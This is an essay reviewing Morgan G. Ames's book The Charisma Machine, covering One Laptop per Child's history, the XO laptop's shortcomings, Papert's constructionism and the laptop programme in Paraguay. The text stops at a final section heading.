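# The Charisma Machine: Morgan G. Ames's study of One Laptop per Child

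## One Laptop per Child and the book about it

One Laptop per Child (OLPC) was a nonprofit that designed a small, low-cost laptop for children and sold it to governments and other organisations, mainly in the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Nicholas Negroponte, a cofounder of the MIT Media Lab, announced the project in 2005. He expected the laptop to cost $100 and hundreds of millions of children to use it. The green-and-white laptop that reached schools, called the XO, cost nearly twice that, and OLPC made just under three million.

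*The Charisma Machine* (MIT Press, November 2019) is a history of One Laptop per Child and an ethnography (a study based on long, close observation) of one place where the project ran. Its author, Morgan G. Ames, wanted to know why the laptop inspired so much faith and why that faith outlasted the evidence. Ames (2019) argues that the makers designed the XO for idealised younger versions of themselves, and that most of the children who received it were nothing like that.

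### The project's history

The idea came from Seymour Papert, an MIT professor who had worked on computers for children since the 1960s. His theory of learning, constructionism, holds that children learn best by making things that matter to them. His earlier projects included the programming language Logo and the Lego Mindstorms robotics kits. Ames told Jenkins (2019), in *Interview with Morgan G. Ames on 'The Charisma Machine'*, that Negroponte often called OLPC "the life's work of Seymour Papert".

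Negroponte presented the plan at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2005. He had $20 million in startup money and several partners in the computer industry, according to Kraemer, Dedrick and Sharma's *One Laptop Per Child* (2009), and he expected to ship 100 to 150 million laptops by the end of 2007. Governments were to buy the laptops in bulk, hand them out, train the teachers and pay for support. Each child would own a laptop instead of borrowing one from school. OLPC at first refused orders of fewer than a million laptops, then lowered the minimum to 250,000 in April 2007 and later dropped it.

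The scheme depended on enormous orders to bring the price down to $100, and it left no room for trials. "This laptop project is not something you have to test," Negroponte told a TED audience, as McCray (2020) recounts in *Selling a Charismatic Technology*. Countries that wanted to try a few thousand first, he said, could go to the back of the line. He was still making the argument in 2009, when he compared laptops to electricity, which nobody would test against a control group. Warschauer and Ames (2010), in *Can One Laptop per Child Save the World's Poor?*, quote the comparison with some disbelief. It assumes the benefit that a trial would have tested. The evidence in favour of school laptops came from programmes such as Maine's, in which schools owned the machines, trained their teachers and revised the curriculum, and OLPC proposed to go ahead without most of that.

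A public showing followed in November 2005, at a United Nations summit in Tunis. Ames (2021) describes a bright-green mock-up edged in black rubber, with a yellow hand crank. Negroponte told the audience that one minute of cranking would run the laptop for forty minutes. When Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, tried the crank, it broke off. Ames told Jenkins that African delegates had more serious concerns about the environmental impact of so many machines and about one more form of northern control over Africa.

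Education Week (2007) reported in May that Nigeria alone had ordered a million laptops and that Negroponte expected to have five million orders by the autumn, which was his condition for starting full production. Kraemer and colleagues found that Brazil, Libya and Nigeria had each made early commitments to a million laptops, but that all three commitments fell through. Nigeria dropped its former president's pledge, partly because the laptop no longer cost $100. Libyan officials worried that the XO lacked Windows, and they chose Intel's rival cheap laptop, the Classmate, after Intel offered donated machines and teacher training. OLPC's manufacturer, the Taiwanese company Quanta, began production anyway in December 2007 and had made 370,500 laptops by the third quarter of 2008.

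OLPC also turned to private donors. In November 2007 it offered Americans two laptops for $399, one of which went to a child abroad, and sold about 167,000 units. A year later it repeated the offer and sold 12,500. By then, people who wanted a small, cheap computer had other choices. Asus had released its Eee PC in 2007 and sold more than 300,000 in four months, and sales of such machines, known as netbooks, reached 10 million in 2008.

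Kraemer and colleagues give OLPC some credit for that market and suggest that the project may have done more for children by frightening the industry into making cheap computers than by making its own. Ames is more cautious. She told Young (2019), in *What Happened to the '$100 Laptop'?*, that low-power devices existed before the XO, and that the Chromebooks that later filled American classrooms depended on online storage, which OLPC never did well. She does think OLPC helped popularise the idea of a computer for every pupil. The timing supports Kraemer and colleagues' view, at least on price. But netbook makers sold mainly to people in cities, and the poorest rural children were no closer to having a laptop.

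The strain split the organisation. Walter Bender, Negroponte's longtime colleague and OLPC's president for software and content, had led the work on Sugar, the XO's open-source interface. Fox News' *low cost laptop team loses key player* reported that Bender took charge of deployment after the first run of laptops reached fewer children than planned, then resigned in April 2008. In *where is Walter?*, his farewell message to Sugar's developers, Bender (2008) mentioned no quarrel and wrote about building a community around free software for learning. He was blunter in an interview the same month, Xconomy's *One Laptop Per Child Foundation No Longer a Disruptive Force, Bender Fears*. He said Negroponte now wanted to make decision-makers comfortable, which meant playing down Sugar and working with Microsoft on a Windows version of the XO. Bender thought a nonprofit should demonstrate a better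 way and let the market follow. Negroponte also had a case, because only governments could buy on the scale he had promised, and some of them were asking for Windows.

In 2010 OLPC split in two. A foundation in Boston, led by Negroponte, was responsible for new hardware and laptop donations, while an association in Miami handled manufacturing and paying customers. Bender returned that October to work with the association after it assured him that it would support projects in the field. That summer, Negroponte had repeated his claim that one could give a child a connected laptop and walk away. Warschauer and Ames set this beside Bender's answer that "Building a learning environment is hard work". The Boston foundation closed in 2014, but the association kept selling laptops.

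By August 2010 customers had received or ordered about 1.5 million XOs. In her 2015 conference paper *Charismatic Technology*, Ames put sales at about 2.5 million, roughly two percent of Negroponte's forecast for 2007. She told Young in 2019 that OLPC had made just under three million machines in all. Uruguay and Peru bought about a million each. Rwanda, the only African country to go beyond a pilot, bought about 250,000. OLPC's early publicity had shown smiling African children, but most of the laptops went to Latin America. Ames gave Jenkins two reasons for this. The region had a long-standing interest in open-source software, and most of its countries are at least middle-income. The second probably mattered more, since over 80 percent of the laptops received or ordered by 2010 went to countries that the World Bank classed as high or upper-middle income.

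### The XO as promised and as delivered

The hand crank was the laptop's most famous feature, but no working prototype ever had one. In April 2006, less than five months after Tunis, Negroponte told a conference in Boston that the machine would come without it (Spooner, 2006, *The Lessons of the $100 Laptop*). Every XO that Ames knew of in use charged from an ordinary wall adapter. The designers added two antenna "ears" beside the screen, partly to fill the visual gap left by the crank. Journalists went on mentioning the crank for years.

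Two other features did exist but worked badly. The first was a mesh network, in which laptops connect directly and relay signals to one another, so that children can share work without a central access point. Ames writes that the first XOs were underpowered and ground to a halt if more than a few connected, and later versions of the software left the mesh out. The second was a "view source" key, meant to show a child the code behind a program, similar to a feature web browsers had long offered. The key often did nothing, and in months of observation Ames never saw anyone use it.

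Mary Lou Jepsen, a founding contributor to OLPC, invented a screen for the laptop that a child could swivel, fold flat like an e-book, and read in full sunlight with the backlight off. Its weakness was that no other screen would fit the laptop. Warschauer and Ames found that a replacement cost $65 in Paraguay or $85 on Amazon. In Uruguay, one in four technical problems required a new screen.

OLPC expected children to do most of the repairs. Papert had claimed that an eight-year-old could do 90 percent of technical support and a twelve-year-old all of it, and OLPC's leaders boasted that the XO laptop was easy to take apart. Cost-cutting and compromises with manufacturers undermined much of this plan. Even in Uruguay, which had 40 local repair centres and repaired laptops free or at a subsidised price, a 2010 survey found 27.4 percent of the machines out of action, more than half of them because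 of breakage.

Ames wrote or co-wrote most of this account of the XO's faults, but the Uruguayan breakage rate comes from that country's own laptop programme, which had every reason to want the machines to work. The critics also saw strengths in the engineering: Warschauer and Ames credited OLPC with advances in screens, low-power computing and collaborative software, and Kraemer and colleagues thought the sealed, sunlight-readable design showed a good grasp of conditions in poor rural schools.

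Published figures for the laptop's price differ by a third or more. In *Charismatic Technology*, Ames gives $188 as the lowest price OLPC reached, and her article with Warschauer specifies that this was the price per laptop in a bulk order. Young, writing for the education news site EdSurge, says "about $130" without giving a basis for it. That figure matches a low that OLPC's costs reached during development. According to the Benton Institute's *OLPC's $100 Laptop was going to Change the World*, a summary of press coverage, the team reached that low only by cutting features until the laptop hardly worked, and the price then rose to around $180. Young's figure therefore most likely refers to a version that no school could have used, while governments paid $188.

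| Figure | Date | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2005 | Target price | Kraemer and colleagues |
| $130 | During development | Lowest cost of an inadequate design | Benton Institute |
| $175 | May 2007 | Price per machine before mass production | Education Week |
| $188 | 2008 to 2010 | Price per laptop in a bulk order | Warschauer and Ames |
| $199 | 2009 | Price on OLPC's website for donors | Kraemer and colleagues |
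| $399 | November 2007 | Two laptops, one for the buyer and one for a child | Kraemer and colleagues |

These sums don't include what governments had to spend after buying the laptops. Deployment added 5 to 10 percent to the cost of each machine, not counting teacher training, software or repairs. Warschauer and Ames cite an estimate of about $75 per pupil per year for a whole programme, when Rwanda's total spending on primary education was about $109 per pupil per year. A laptop that actually cost $100 would have made the programme less expensive, but still not affordable.

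### Ames and *The Charisma Machine*

Ames began following OLPC in 2008 and wrote her Stanford doctoral dissertation, *From MIT to Paraguay* (2013), about it. When the book appeared, she was teaching data science at the University of California, Berkeley, as an assistant adjunct professor in its School of Information.

For the history, Ames read OLPC's mailing lists, wikis and discussion boards, along with forty years of its founders' publications, and interviewed some of the developers. The lists are valuable because they preserve what contributors told one another while building the machine, before anyone had to explain the project's failure. Ames told Jenkins that she had read dozens, even hundreds, of discussions in which contributors compared the XO with the Commodores and Apple IIs of their childhoods.

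To study the laptop in use, Ames spent seven months with a project in Paraguay run by a local organisation, Paraguay Educa. She did most of this fieldwork in 2010 and returned in 2013, as she confirmed to Jenkins and as *Learning consumption* (Ames 2016) also records. (Her dissertation counts six months; the return visit may account for the seventh.) Paraguay Educa was a favourable case, with about 10,000 laptops and unusually good support, so any trouble there is hard to blame on neglect. It is a less certain guide to Peru, where a ministry sent hundreds of thousands of laptops to schools that often had no internet connection and sometimes no electricity. Ames had some basis for comparison, since she and Warschauer had also done case studies in Uruguay, Mexico and the United States.

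Interviews can be unreliable, and Ames acknowledges one such problem in her published errata. She withdraws a sentence about how one of the people behind the Paraguayan project first heard of OLPC, because another member of the team disputed the timing. She notes that the detail does not matter to the story.

The book moves from the laptop's makers to its users. The introduction explains what Ames means by a charismatic technology, and chapter one traces OLPC's beliefs about children and schools back to MIT's computer hackers of the 1960s. Chapter two follows the design of the XO. Chapter three turns to Paraguay, where Paraguay Educa started work in 2008, and describes the labour it took to make the laptops function there. Chapter four looks at what children did with them in their own time, and chapter five at the few young people whom OLPC would have counted as successes. Chapter six recounts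 a 2010 visit by Bender, for which the local team and the schools put on a display of success. The conclusion discusses OLPC's legacy and similar projects. One appendix assesses Paraguay Educa's project, and the other describes Ames's methods.

The book won three prizes, including the 2020 Best Information Science Book Award from the Association for Information Science and Technology (ASIS&T). ASIS&T's *The Charisma Machine to Receive 2020 Best Information Science Book Award* (2020) explains that the award goes to the previous year's most outstanding contribution to information science. The Society for the History of Technology (2020) awarded the book the Sally Hacker Prize. Its judges praised Ames's use of anthropology and cultural studies and her clear writing, which they thought would serve readers outside universities. They recommended the introduction as a primer in the ideas that historians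 of technology use.

The 2021 Computer History Museum Prize came from SIGCIS, a group of historians of computing within the Society for the History of Technology, not from the museum. According to SIGCIS's *Computer History Museum Prize*, the money comes from the estate of the networking pioneer Paul Baran, who chose the name to honour the museum's work in the field. The judges' citation, SIGCIS's *2021 Computer History Museum Prize* (2021), singled out Ames's decision to put the laptop's users at the centre of the story and to go and see them. Two of the three prizes came from historians of technology and the third from information scientists. They are good evidence of the book's standing as history, but little evidence of whether the laptops improved anyone's schooling.

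McCray, a historian of technology, admired the book but thought its history left out the "appropriate technology" movement of the 1960s and 1970s. That movement, which E. F. Schumacher championed in *Small Is Beautiful* (1973), called for cheap tools that suited local conditions and that people could maintain themselves. McCray sees OLPC as a late and uneasy descendant of it, combined with the older ambition of modernising poor countries. The omission matters for understanding where the project's ideals came from, because the idea of a cheap, rugged, repairable machine for poor villages had admirers well outside MIT long before anyone there proposed to build one.

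## Charismatic technology and the child the laptop was designed for

OLPC's supporters kept their faith in the laptop after its faults became public, which admiration for cheap, rugged machines does not explain. Ames's explanation starts with the German sociologist Max Weber's account of why people accept authority. They obey a king out of tradition, and an official because the law gives the office its powers. They follow a prophet because they believe the prophet has extraordinary, even divine, powers. Weber called this last kind charismatic authority, and a prophet has it only if followers believe.

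Weber wrote about charisma in leaders, and Ames extended the idea to objects in her 2015 paper. She defined a charismatic technology as one whose power comes more from what people expect it to do than from what it is. Supporters of OLPC told stories of children who taught their parents to read, and of a village where the XO's screen was the only source of light. Ames thinks these stories are probably apocryphal (the village story leaves out how anyone recharged the laptop), but journalists and technologists repeated them eagerly.

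Charisma in this sense also persists despite contrary evidence. One of the clearest cases predates the XO. In 1982 Papert and Negroponte, with French government backing, set up a centre in Paris that put Papert's Logo language into classrooms there and in Dakar, Senegal. Ames (2018), in *Hackers, Computers, and Cooperation*, recounts that Papert quit within a year and a new French government closed the centre. *MIT Technology Review* reported that the planners had not allowed for widespread illiteracy, although Logo depended on written English. Two decades later, OLPC's website described Dakar as confirmation that poor and rural children take to computers as naturally as children anywhere.

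Ames attributes this persistence to the way a charismatic technology reinforces its admirers' existing beliefs. A programmer who remembers school as dull and computers as thrilling takes OLPC as confirmation that he was right and that millions of children could be like him. Ames therefore calls charisma conservative. OLPC promised to overturn schooling, but the promise appealed to people because it fit what they already thought and put people like them at the top of the new order.

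Such agreement can make criticism seem out of place. In the 2006 TED talk that Young quotes, Negroponte said that people did not want to criticise a humanitarian nonprofit and that doing so was "a little bit stupid, actually". The only objection he allowed was that his team might fail to build the laptop, and he did not mention whether children would learn anything from it.

Negroponte was charismatic himself, and he liked to throw an XO across a stage to show how tough it was. But Ames told Jenkins that in many of the places that adopted the laptop, people hardly knew who he was, and the machine itself came to stand for OLPC's ideas. Still, the laptop's charisma and Negroponte's were not entirely separate, since somebody in each country had to approve the purchase, and he spent 2006 travelling the world to pitch it.

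Ames also distinguishes charisma from fetishism, in which people treat an object's physical form as the source of its power. OLPC's supporters could give up the hand crank without losing interest because they cared about what the laptop would do for children. She does not formally distinguish charisma from hype, but her definition implies a difference. Hype is what advertisers and journalists say about a product, and it can end if the product is bad enough. Advertisers can exploit charisma too, but it is a belief that the audience already partly holds, and it can last after the product is gone.

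### Railways, radio and hindsight

Ames places the XO at the end of a long line of charismatic machines. Drawing on the historian David Nye, she describes America's enthusiasm for railways between 1828, when the first rails were laid in Baltimore, and 1869, when the transcontinental line met in Utah. People expected railways to abolish distance, end manual labour and bring prosperity to every town they reached. Railways took far more money, time and lives than anyone had expected, and did not always bring prosperity. Americans stayed enthusiastic about them for some time anyway, and later transferred that enthusiasm to highways and airports.

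Radio is a closer parallel. According to the historian Susan Douglas, Americans in 1924 expected it to educate the masses, stop politicians from inflaming mobs and end regional jealousies. Educators and amateur operators, almost all of them men and boys, hoped it would escape political and commercial control. Businesses then discovered how much money they could make from advertising. Governments either took over the airwaves or shared them with industry, and by the 1930s the amateurs had lost. Ames sees the "Radio Boys" of the 1920s, who built their own sets and considered tinkering a kind of rebellion, as forerunners of the computer hackers who inspired Papert.

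Ames accepts that both technologies changed society enormously. She draws on Vincent Mosco, a scholar of myths about technology, who argues that a technology has its greatest effects after the excitement has faded, when people have worked out how to fit it into ordinary life. Charisma is therefore a reason to distrust a technology's specific promises, above all the promise of quick change without any politics, but it does not by itself suggest that the technology will fail.

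The railway also fits poorly with the claim that charisma is conservative. It may well have appealed to Americans by affirming their belief in progress and westward expansion, but it also changed the country. Ames is persuasive about why people want such technologies, but less so about her claim that they "ultimately reinforce the status quo".

It is also unclear whether anyone can identify a charismatic technology before it disappoints. Ames suggests looking for a gap between what supporters assume and what users do, and for supporters who keep their ideals even when shown that gap. Neither sign can appear until people have used the technology for a while. Some warnings did come early for OLPC, though. By 2007 Negroponte had refused trials and called the project "probably the only hope" when he talked about ending poverty and creating peace.

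In 2015 Ames named two possible successors, MOOCs (free online courses with huge enrolments) and makerspaces (workshops where people share tools and build things). This shows she could apply the idea to technologies whose outcomes were still unknown, but it is a weak test because she did not say what would count against calling a technology charismatic. Nearly all her historical examples are technologies famous enough to have left a record of enthusiasm. She mentions chalkboards and overhead projectors, which had large and lasting effects on schools, but does not systematically ask how unglamorous inventions fared compared with glamorous ones.

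She would reply that this mistakes her purpose. She says repeatedly that she is not trying to prove charisma wrong, and that what matters is whether it is still alive. She also grants that it can be useful. She cites the computer scientist Rob Kling's view that faith in machines helped hold Americans together during the Depression, and in CITRIS's *Morgan Ames on the Life, Death, and Legacy* (2021), an interview with a University of California research centre, she credits charisma with bringing people together against long odds. This is a fair answer as sociology, but a minister deciding whether to buy laptops would still need evidence from a trial.

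### Papert's constructionism

The beliefs that made the XO attractive came largely from Papert. Before joining MIT he spent five years in Geneva with the psychologist Jean Piaget, whose theory, constructivism, holds that children build their own understanding by fitting new experiences to what they already know. Papert's constructionism adds the making of things, and it emphasises the body and passion. His favourite example came from his own early childhood, when he played with differential gears, which let a car's wheels turn at different speeds. He later used them to think about mathematics, and wrote in *Mindstorms* (1980) that he "fell in love with the gears".

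Papert called such things "objects-to-think-with". A good one has a low floor, so a very young child can start using it, and no ceiling, so the child never outgrows it. He knew other children might not care for gears. But a computer could become a different object for each child, and he called it "the Proteus of machines", after the Greek god who could change his shape.

Logo was his main demonstration. The child steers a "turtle", either a small robot or a triangle on a screen, with commands such as "forward" and "right". To draw a square, the turtle goes forward and turns 90 degrees, four times. A child who walks in a circle can work out that the turtle can draw one by going forward a little, turning a little, and repeating. If each turn is one degree, 360 repetitions bring the turtle back to where it began, and the 360-sided figure looks like a circle. The child has used geometry without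 having to memorise it. When the turtle goes wrong, the child looks for the mistake and fixes it, as a programmer debugs a program, and has no reason to feel stupid.

Papert thought children could learn mathematics this way, just as a child learns French by spending a year in France. Bender made a broader case for the laptop in *Confessions of a Fundamentalist*, the abstract of a talk, writing that the project was about access, equity and giving a chance to learn to children who did not have one. That argument depends on the laptop being a good way to give them that chance, but not on every child loving programming.

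Ames finds much to like in Papert's theory, including its respect for children, but objects that he left other people out of it. A child learning French in France has adults who speak, correct and explain, and a strong wish to be understood. Research on Logo in the 1970s and 1980s pointed to the same omission. At Kent State University, nine six-year-olds who used Logo with researchers for six weeks became better at reflecting on their own thinking, compared with nine who had ordinary computer instruction. At Edinburgh, Tim O'Shea found that the benefits disappeared when the researchers left and a teacher took over. A series of studies in New York City schools found little or no difference between children who used Logo and those who did not.

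The Kent State study was tiny, but together with O'Shea's result it suggests that having a skilled adult in the room mattered more than the software. Roy Pea, one of the New York researchers, concluded that any path towards competence that another person helps arrange is a curriculum, whereas Papert had promised learning without one.

Papert did not accept that such tests could settle the matter. In *Mindstorms* he wrote that a psychologist who had tested him at age two, before and after the gears, would have missed an effect that took many years to show. In *Computer Criticism vs. Technocentric Thinking*, Papert (1987) called the computer "a medium of human expression" that would one day have its Shakespeares. He thought asking "does Logo work?" was "technocentric" because it meant crediting the technology with results that depended on the surrounding culture.

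Papert had a point, since nobody would expect pencils to have one fixed effect on children. But the same reasoning counts against OLPC's plan to send one laptop into many very different cultures and expect similar results. It also doesn't answer O'Shea's finding, because adult help is a large part of the culture that Papert said mattered.

### School as factory and the technically precocious boy

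Papert saw School, which he wrote with a capital S, as the enemy of children's natural curiosity. In *The Children's Machine* (1993) he wrote that schoolwork had "no intrinsic value" and divided people into "yearners", who keep a child's independence of mind, and "schoolers", who have learned to depend on others' approval. He predicted that computers would help schools to "wither away". Ames calls this picture the school as factory. It leaves out how often American schools have changed, for example by adding kindergartens and school lunches and by desegregating. It also leaves out the hope that public schools might narrow the gap between rich and poor children, which Papert's private market in education had no obvious way of doing.

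Papert's view of teachers was less consistent. He wrote that children learn best "without being taught", but then advised teachers on how to use Logo in lessons. OLPC inherited this inconsistency. Its leaders complained in public about drunk and absent teachers, while the local projects trained teachers and relied on them.

Ames traces the hostility to school back to the hackers of MIT in the 1960s, though many of them had done very well at school. These young men stayed up all night with the university's computers, and by "hacking" they meant clever, playful programming. The journalist Steven Levy later summarised their principles, which included unlimited access to computers and mistrust of authority. Papert joined the all-night sessions and decided that children might enjoy the same thing, which he called "a thought that changed my life".

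The child Ames describes is the technically precocious boy. She told Jenkins that this figure comes partly from practical support, such as parents who buy a computer and help when it goes wrong, and partly from a century of messages that boys are natural tinkerers. Those messages run from *The Boy Mechanic*, a 1913 book of 700 projects, through construction toys to video games. She calls the result a social imaginary, a shared picture that a group uses to understand itself and others. OLPC spoke of both girls and boys, but Ames finds the imagined boy in the laptop's design, in software centred on programming and a network meant to let children escape adult control.

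Mark Guzdial, a computer scientist, admired the book but did not see what gender had to do with it. In *Developing Computational Solutions With Humility* (2020), he objects that "boys" diminishes Cynthia Solomon, who helped create Logo, Paula Bontá, who helped develop the XO's popular Turtle Art program, and Mary Lou Jepsen, OLPC's chief technology officer. His objection corrects any impression that men alone built the laptop, but it doesn't quite answer Ames's argument, which concerns the child the designers imagined, since women can design for an imagined boy too. Still, Ames's reading of the hardware is an interpretation, as a girl might also want to program, or to send messages that her teacher can't see. The history of toys and hackers supports the gender claim better than the mesh network does.

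The word "precocious" is better supported, because most children never took to programming computers even where computers were common. When Ames asked friends who had worked on OLPC about this evidence, they often answered with the hope that the XO would appeal to nearly all children, even if earlier machines might have appealed only to some.

### Nostalgic design

The imagined boy influenced the decision to give the XO a weak processor. OLPC wanted a laptop that used very little energy, a sensible aim where electricity was scarce. But contributors also justified the low specifications by comparing the XO to the Commodores and Apple IIs of their childhoods, which had captivated them despite having little memory and simple graphics.

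Ames calls this nostalgic design. One flaw is that children in the 1980s had little to compare a Commodore with, while children with an XO wanted the web. The XO handled the web's music and video badly. Another flaw is that the old machines had never captivated children in general. Many of the programmers Ames met admitted that other children with computers at home had not shared their obsession.

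Their memories also left out the people who had helped them. Self-described hackers in Silicon Valley and Boston told Ames that they had taught themselves to program, but she found that all of them had grown up with a stable home and middle-class resources, and often a father who was a programmer or an engineer. Somebody had also paid for their computers and software. In 1984, Logo alone cost $59.95 for the Commodore 64 and as much as $400 for the Apple II, not including the computer. The interviews show that "self-taught" was a poor description of how these hackers had learned, though not how much help a child needs, because Ames was talking to people who had succeeded. OLPC had built its plan on that description.

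Some readers recognised themselves in the book, including the programmer Al Sweigart, who as a child had taught himself BASIC by writing little games. He gave the book five stars and recalls in *Book Review* (Sweigart, 2021) that he had loved the idea of OLPC because he shared its promoters' upbringing.

The need to save power would have pushed the designers toward a weak processor even without nostalgia, but their nostalgia made them think children would hardly notice how weak it was.

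### Replies and objections

Not all constructionists have treated the book as an attack. Yasmin Kafai, who helped develop Scratch, a popular children's programming environment descended from Logo, endorsed it as required reading for enthusiasts of educational technology. The publisher had asked for the endorsement, which Ames reproduces on her website, so it is not an independent review. But Kafai had worked in Papert's tradition and had little reason to welcome a careless account of it.

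Other constructionists describe their movement in ways that are hard to reconcile with Ames's charge of individualism. The *Introduction* to an MIT Press volume on fifty years of constructionism calls the movement's ways of teaching humane, collaborative and cooperative. Scratch supports this description to some extent, because its website lets children adapt and share one another's programs. Ames acknowledges the movement's interest in learning from peers, but she builds her case mainly on Papert's own books, so the charge fits him better than it fits his successors as a whole.

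Constructionist projects have also reached children who don't fit the hacker stereotype. Hooper (1998), an MIT dissertation, describes five years of work with elementary pupils at Paige Academy, an African-centred community school, where children used a version of Logo to make video games, animations and interactive stories. This is good evidence that privileged white boys aren't the only children who can enjoy programming. But Hooper was there helping throughout the five years, so the study doesn't support giving children laptops without further help.

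Bender defended OLPC in a similar way. OLPC News' *Worst Practices in ICT for Education* reports his reply to a list of common mistakes in school technology, which began with dumping hardware in schools. He answered each item with examples from Paraguay Educa and Plan Ceibal, Uruguay's national laptop programme. This is a fair defence of the people who ran those two projects, but a weaker defence of the original plan, because the projects did well by adding the support that Negroponte had said a country could do without.

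Ames's concept of charisma also makes it hard to tell devotion from reasoned disagreement. If the sign of charisma is devotion despite contrary evidence, then a teacher who has read the Logo studies and thinks they measured the wrong things looks much like someone captivated by the technology. Ames has good reason to doubt Papert, who dismissed inconvenient research and attacked the researchers, but other supporters may have reached their view through argument or long classroom experience. To distinguish the two, one would have to ask supporters what evidence would change their minds.

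McCray makes a related complaint that "imaginary" is too passive a word for an engineering project whose leaders designed a machine and promoted it relentlessly. Juan M. del Nido's 2021 review for the Anthropology Book Forum suggests a more active account. He reads Ames beside Christo Sims's *Disruptive Fixation* (2017), a study of a technology-focused school in Manhattan. Staff and parents there staged and celebrated showpiece activities that made the school feel innovative, even as its teaching grew more conventional. On this account, faith in a technology lasts because people work to maintain it. Del Nido finds the same kind of work in the Paraguayan schools' display for Bender.

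He also notices that people hoped for different things from the laptop. The few Paraguayan children who took up programming wanted good jobs, fluent English and a trip to the United States, and had little interest in becoming MIT hackers. Jeremy Roschelle, who studies learning technology, cautions in *Computers for Learning* (2021) against explaining too much by belief, since some of the reasons XO use declined in Paraguay were mundane. Charisma may explain why adults ordered the XO and kept defending it, but a child with a broken screen will stop using the laptop regardless of what anyone believes.

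## What children and teachers in Paraguay did with the laptops

Few OLPC projects worked harder than Paraguay Educa to keep the laptops running and to help teachers use them. A small group of Paraguayans started the organisation, in 2008 according to Ames. EduTechDebate's *OLPC in Paraguay* (2010) dates the founding to 2007 and says a pilot with 200 laptops followed in 2008. Christoph Derndorfer, who wrote the report, had volunteered with a school laptop project in Nepal. His account is a useful check on Ames because he visited Paraguay in July 2010, the same year she was there, and liked what he saw.

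The project ran in and around Caacupé, a provincial city. In May 2009, all pupils and teachers in grades one to six at nine public schools received XO laptops, according to *Differences in Reading and Mathematics Comprehension* by Ames, Peña and Serafini. The OLPC wiki page *OLPC Paraguay* lists ten schools and 4,000 laptops, and reports that SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks, donated enough for 3,500 children and 150 teachers. A second batch in May 2011 brought the total to 9,000 or 10,000, depending on the source. Ames did most of her fieldwork in 2010, so her figures for that year describe roughly the first 4,000 laptops.

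Ames told CITRIS that in 2010 OLPC's supporters considered the small project in Paraguay a huge success and often cited it to justify the whole idea. Paraguay Educa had a skilled team, good contacts in government and the media, and a willingness to adapt. It never followed Negroponte's advice to hand out laptops and walk away.

### The work of translation

Ames calls what Paraguay Educa did translation. Just as a translator has to know two languages, somebody had to understand both the laptop and the schools of Caacupé to fit one to the other. The organisation at first expected the XO to need little of this. It thought that if it could find the money and the partners, children would take to the machine by themselves, as OLPC had promised.

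According to *Class Acts*, a FLOSS Manuals guide for people running laptop projects, the planners had to obtain a national identity number for each child before handing out the laptops. Paraguayan pupils normally get this number much later. The planners also put a label with the pupil's name inside each battery compartment.

The buildings were a bigger problem. Ames told Jenkins that some schools had no working toilets and that none provided paper or soap. Most classrooms had no sockets for charging laptops, so schools, project staff and parent volunteers installed them. Some of the wire they bought was mislabelled, and those sockets failed. Negroponte had told governments they could pay for laptops out of their textbook budgets, since a $100 laptop used for five years would cost $20 a year, the same amount that countries such as Brazil spent on each pupil's books. But Paraguay had hardly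 any textbook money to redirect. Ames found only one school there that regularly used textbooks, and an evangelical church in Texas paid for them.

Personal, a Paraguayan telecommunications company, connected the schools to the internet and charged nothing for the first two years. Derndorfer reports that all the schools shared one connection of 14 megabits per second. If one class of thirty in each of ten schools had gone online at once, each child would have had less than 50 kilobits per second, about the speed of a dial-up modem.

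The teacher training impressed Derndorfer most. Teachers attended 150 hours of it during school holidays. The most he had known at any other OLPC project was about 80 hours, in Nepal, and around 40 was usual. Fifteen trainers, most local and all experienced in teaching or training, ran the sessions and then helped in classrooms. If a child's program would not start, the trainer could deal with it while the teacher continued the lesson.

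A repair team of one full-time employee, one half-time employee and some interns visited every school each week. Ames (2021) recounts in *Laptops alone can't bridge the digital divide* that when OLPC failed to supply parts, Paraguay Educa bought them from Uruguay, which dealt directly with the manufacturers. Paraguay Educa's programmers also improved the XO's software and shared the results with other countries.

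Ames thinks all this effort achieved only a partial translation. She calls OLPC's promises "brittle" because they broke easily in practice, first in the classroom, and took a lot of labour to repair.

### Why most teachers gave up

Ames described a typical laptop lesson to CITRIS, combining problems she had seen in many classrooms. The teacher has planned an activity, but most of the pupils have forgotten their laptops, forgotten to charge them, or deleted the program the lesson needs. The room has one socket, and batteries that were full at the start of the lesson run out halfway through. The whole school shares a slow internet connection, which stalls when too many pupils use it. Derndorfer, however, found a handful of sockets in most classrooms, and power strips that let more laptops plug in.

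Together, these problems could use up the lesson. Teachers whose pupils normally copied from the blackboard into notebooks already had a method that worked every day and didn't depend on charged laptops. Some teachers were excited about the laptops at first, and Ames rejects Negroponte's description of teachers as drunk or absent. But they were badly paid, had many other demands on their time and often showed signs of burnout. Nearly all of them eventually stopped using the XO in class.

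The few teachers who kept using the laptops planned lessons that pupils could do either on a laptop or in a notebook. This was sensible because teachers could not predict how many laptops would work on a given day. But it also meant that the lessons could not include anything that required a computer, such as programming, which OLPC most wanted children to learn.

Derndorfer saw more promising work. One teacher asked pupils to photograph a tree at home or on the way to school, and the class then compared the pictures and labelled the parts. The exercise made good use of the XO's camera and did not need the web. He also admired the projects that pupils and teachers had made in Scratch, from simple animations to games with several levels. These examples show that good laptop lessons were possible in Caacupé, but not how often they happened. Derndorfer's visit was short and fell partly in the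 holidays, when he could watch teacher training but not lessons. Ames was there for months, so she is the better source on ordinary lessons.

### Breakage

OLPC supplied 1 percent extra laptops as replacements. Ames told Jenkins that just over a year after the first handout, 15 percent of the laptops were inoperable and at least another 15 percent had dead pixels, missing keys or other damage. For 4,000 laptops, that would mean about 40 spares for 600 inoperable ones. The project's staff had believed OLPC's assurances that the XO was too tough to break often. They had worried instead about theft and a black market, but neither materialised.

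*Demo Culture*, an article on the hacker-culture site Hackcurio, notes that the XOs Negroponte threw in his demonstrations landed on carpets and sprung stages, while children in Paraguay dropped theirs on concrete floors and cobbled streets. Screens cracked, chargers failed after children swung or yanked them by the cord, and ordinary typing split the rubbery keyboards. Children could not fix most of this damage, although Papert had said that eight-year-olds could provide technical support.

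Derndorfer estimated that about 20 percent of pupils lacked a working XO in mid-2010, slightly worse than Ames's estimate. He admired the project, so her figure is hard to dismiss as a critic's exaggeration. One reason he gives for so many laptops staying broken, despite weekly visits from a repair team, is that parents had to pay for the parts and many could not afford them. A child could borrow a charger, but a broken screen made the laptop useless. Although the project was meant to give every child the same machine, having a working one came to depend partly on what parents could pay.

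After Paraguay Educa's funding ran low, broken laptops piled up. When Ames returned in 2013, one participant estimated that, counting generously, 40 percent of the laptops were usable, and most of those were seldom used. If that estimate is right, the project had almost stopped.

### What children did in their own time

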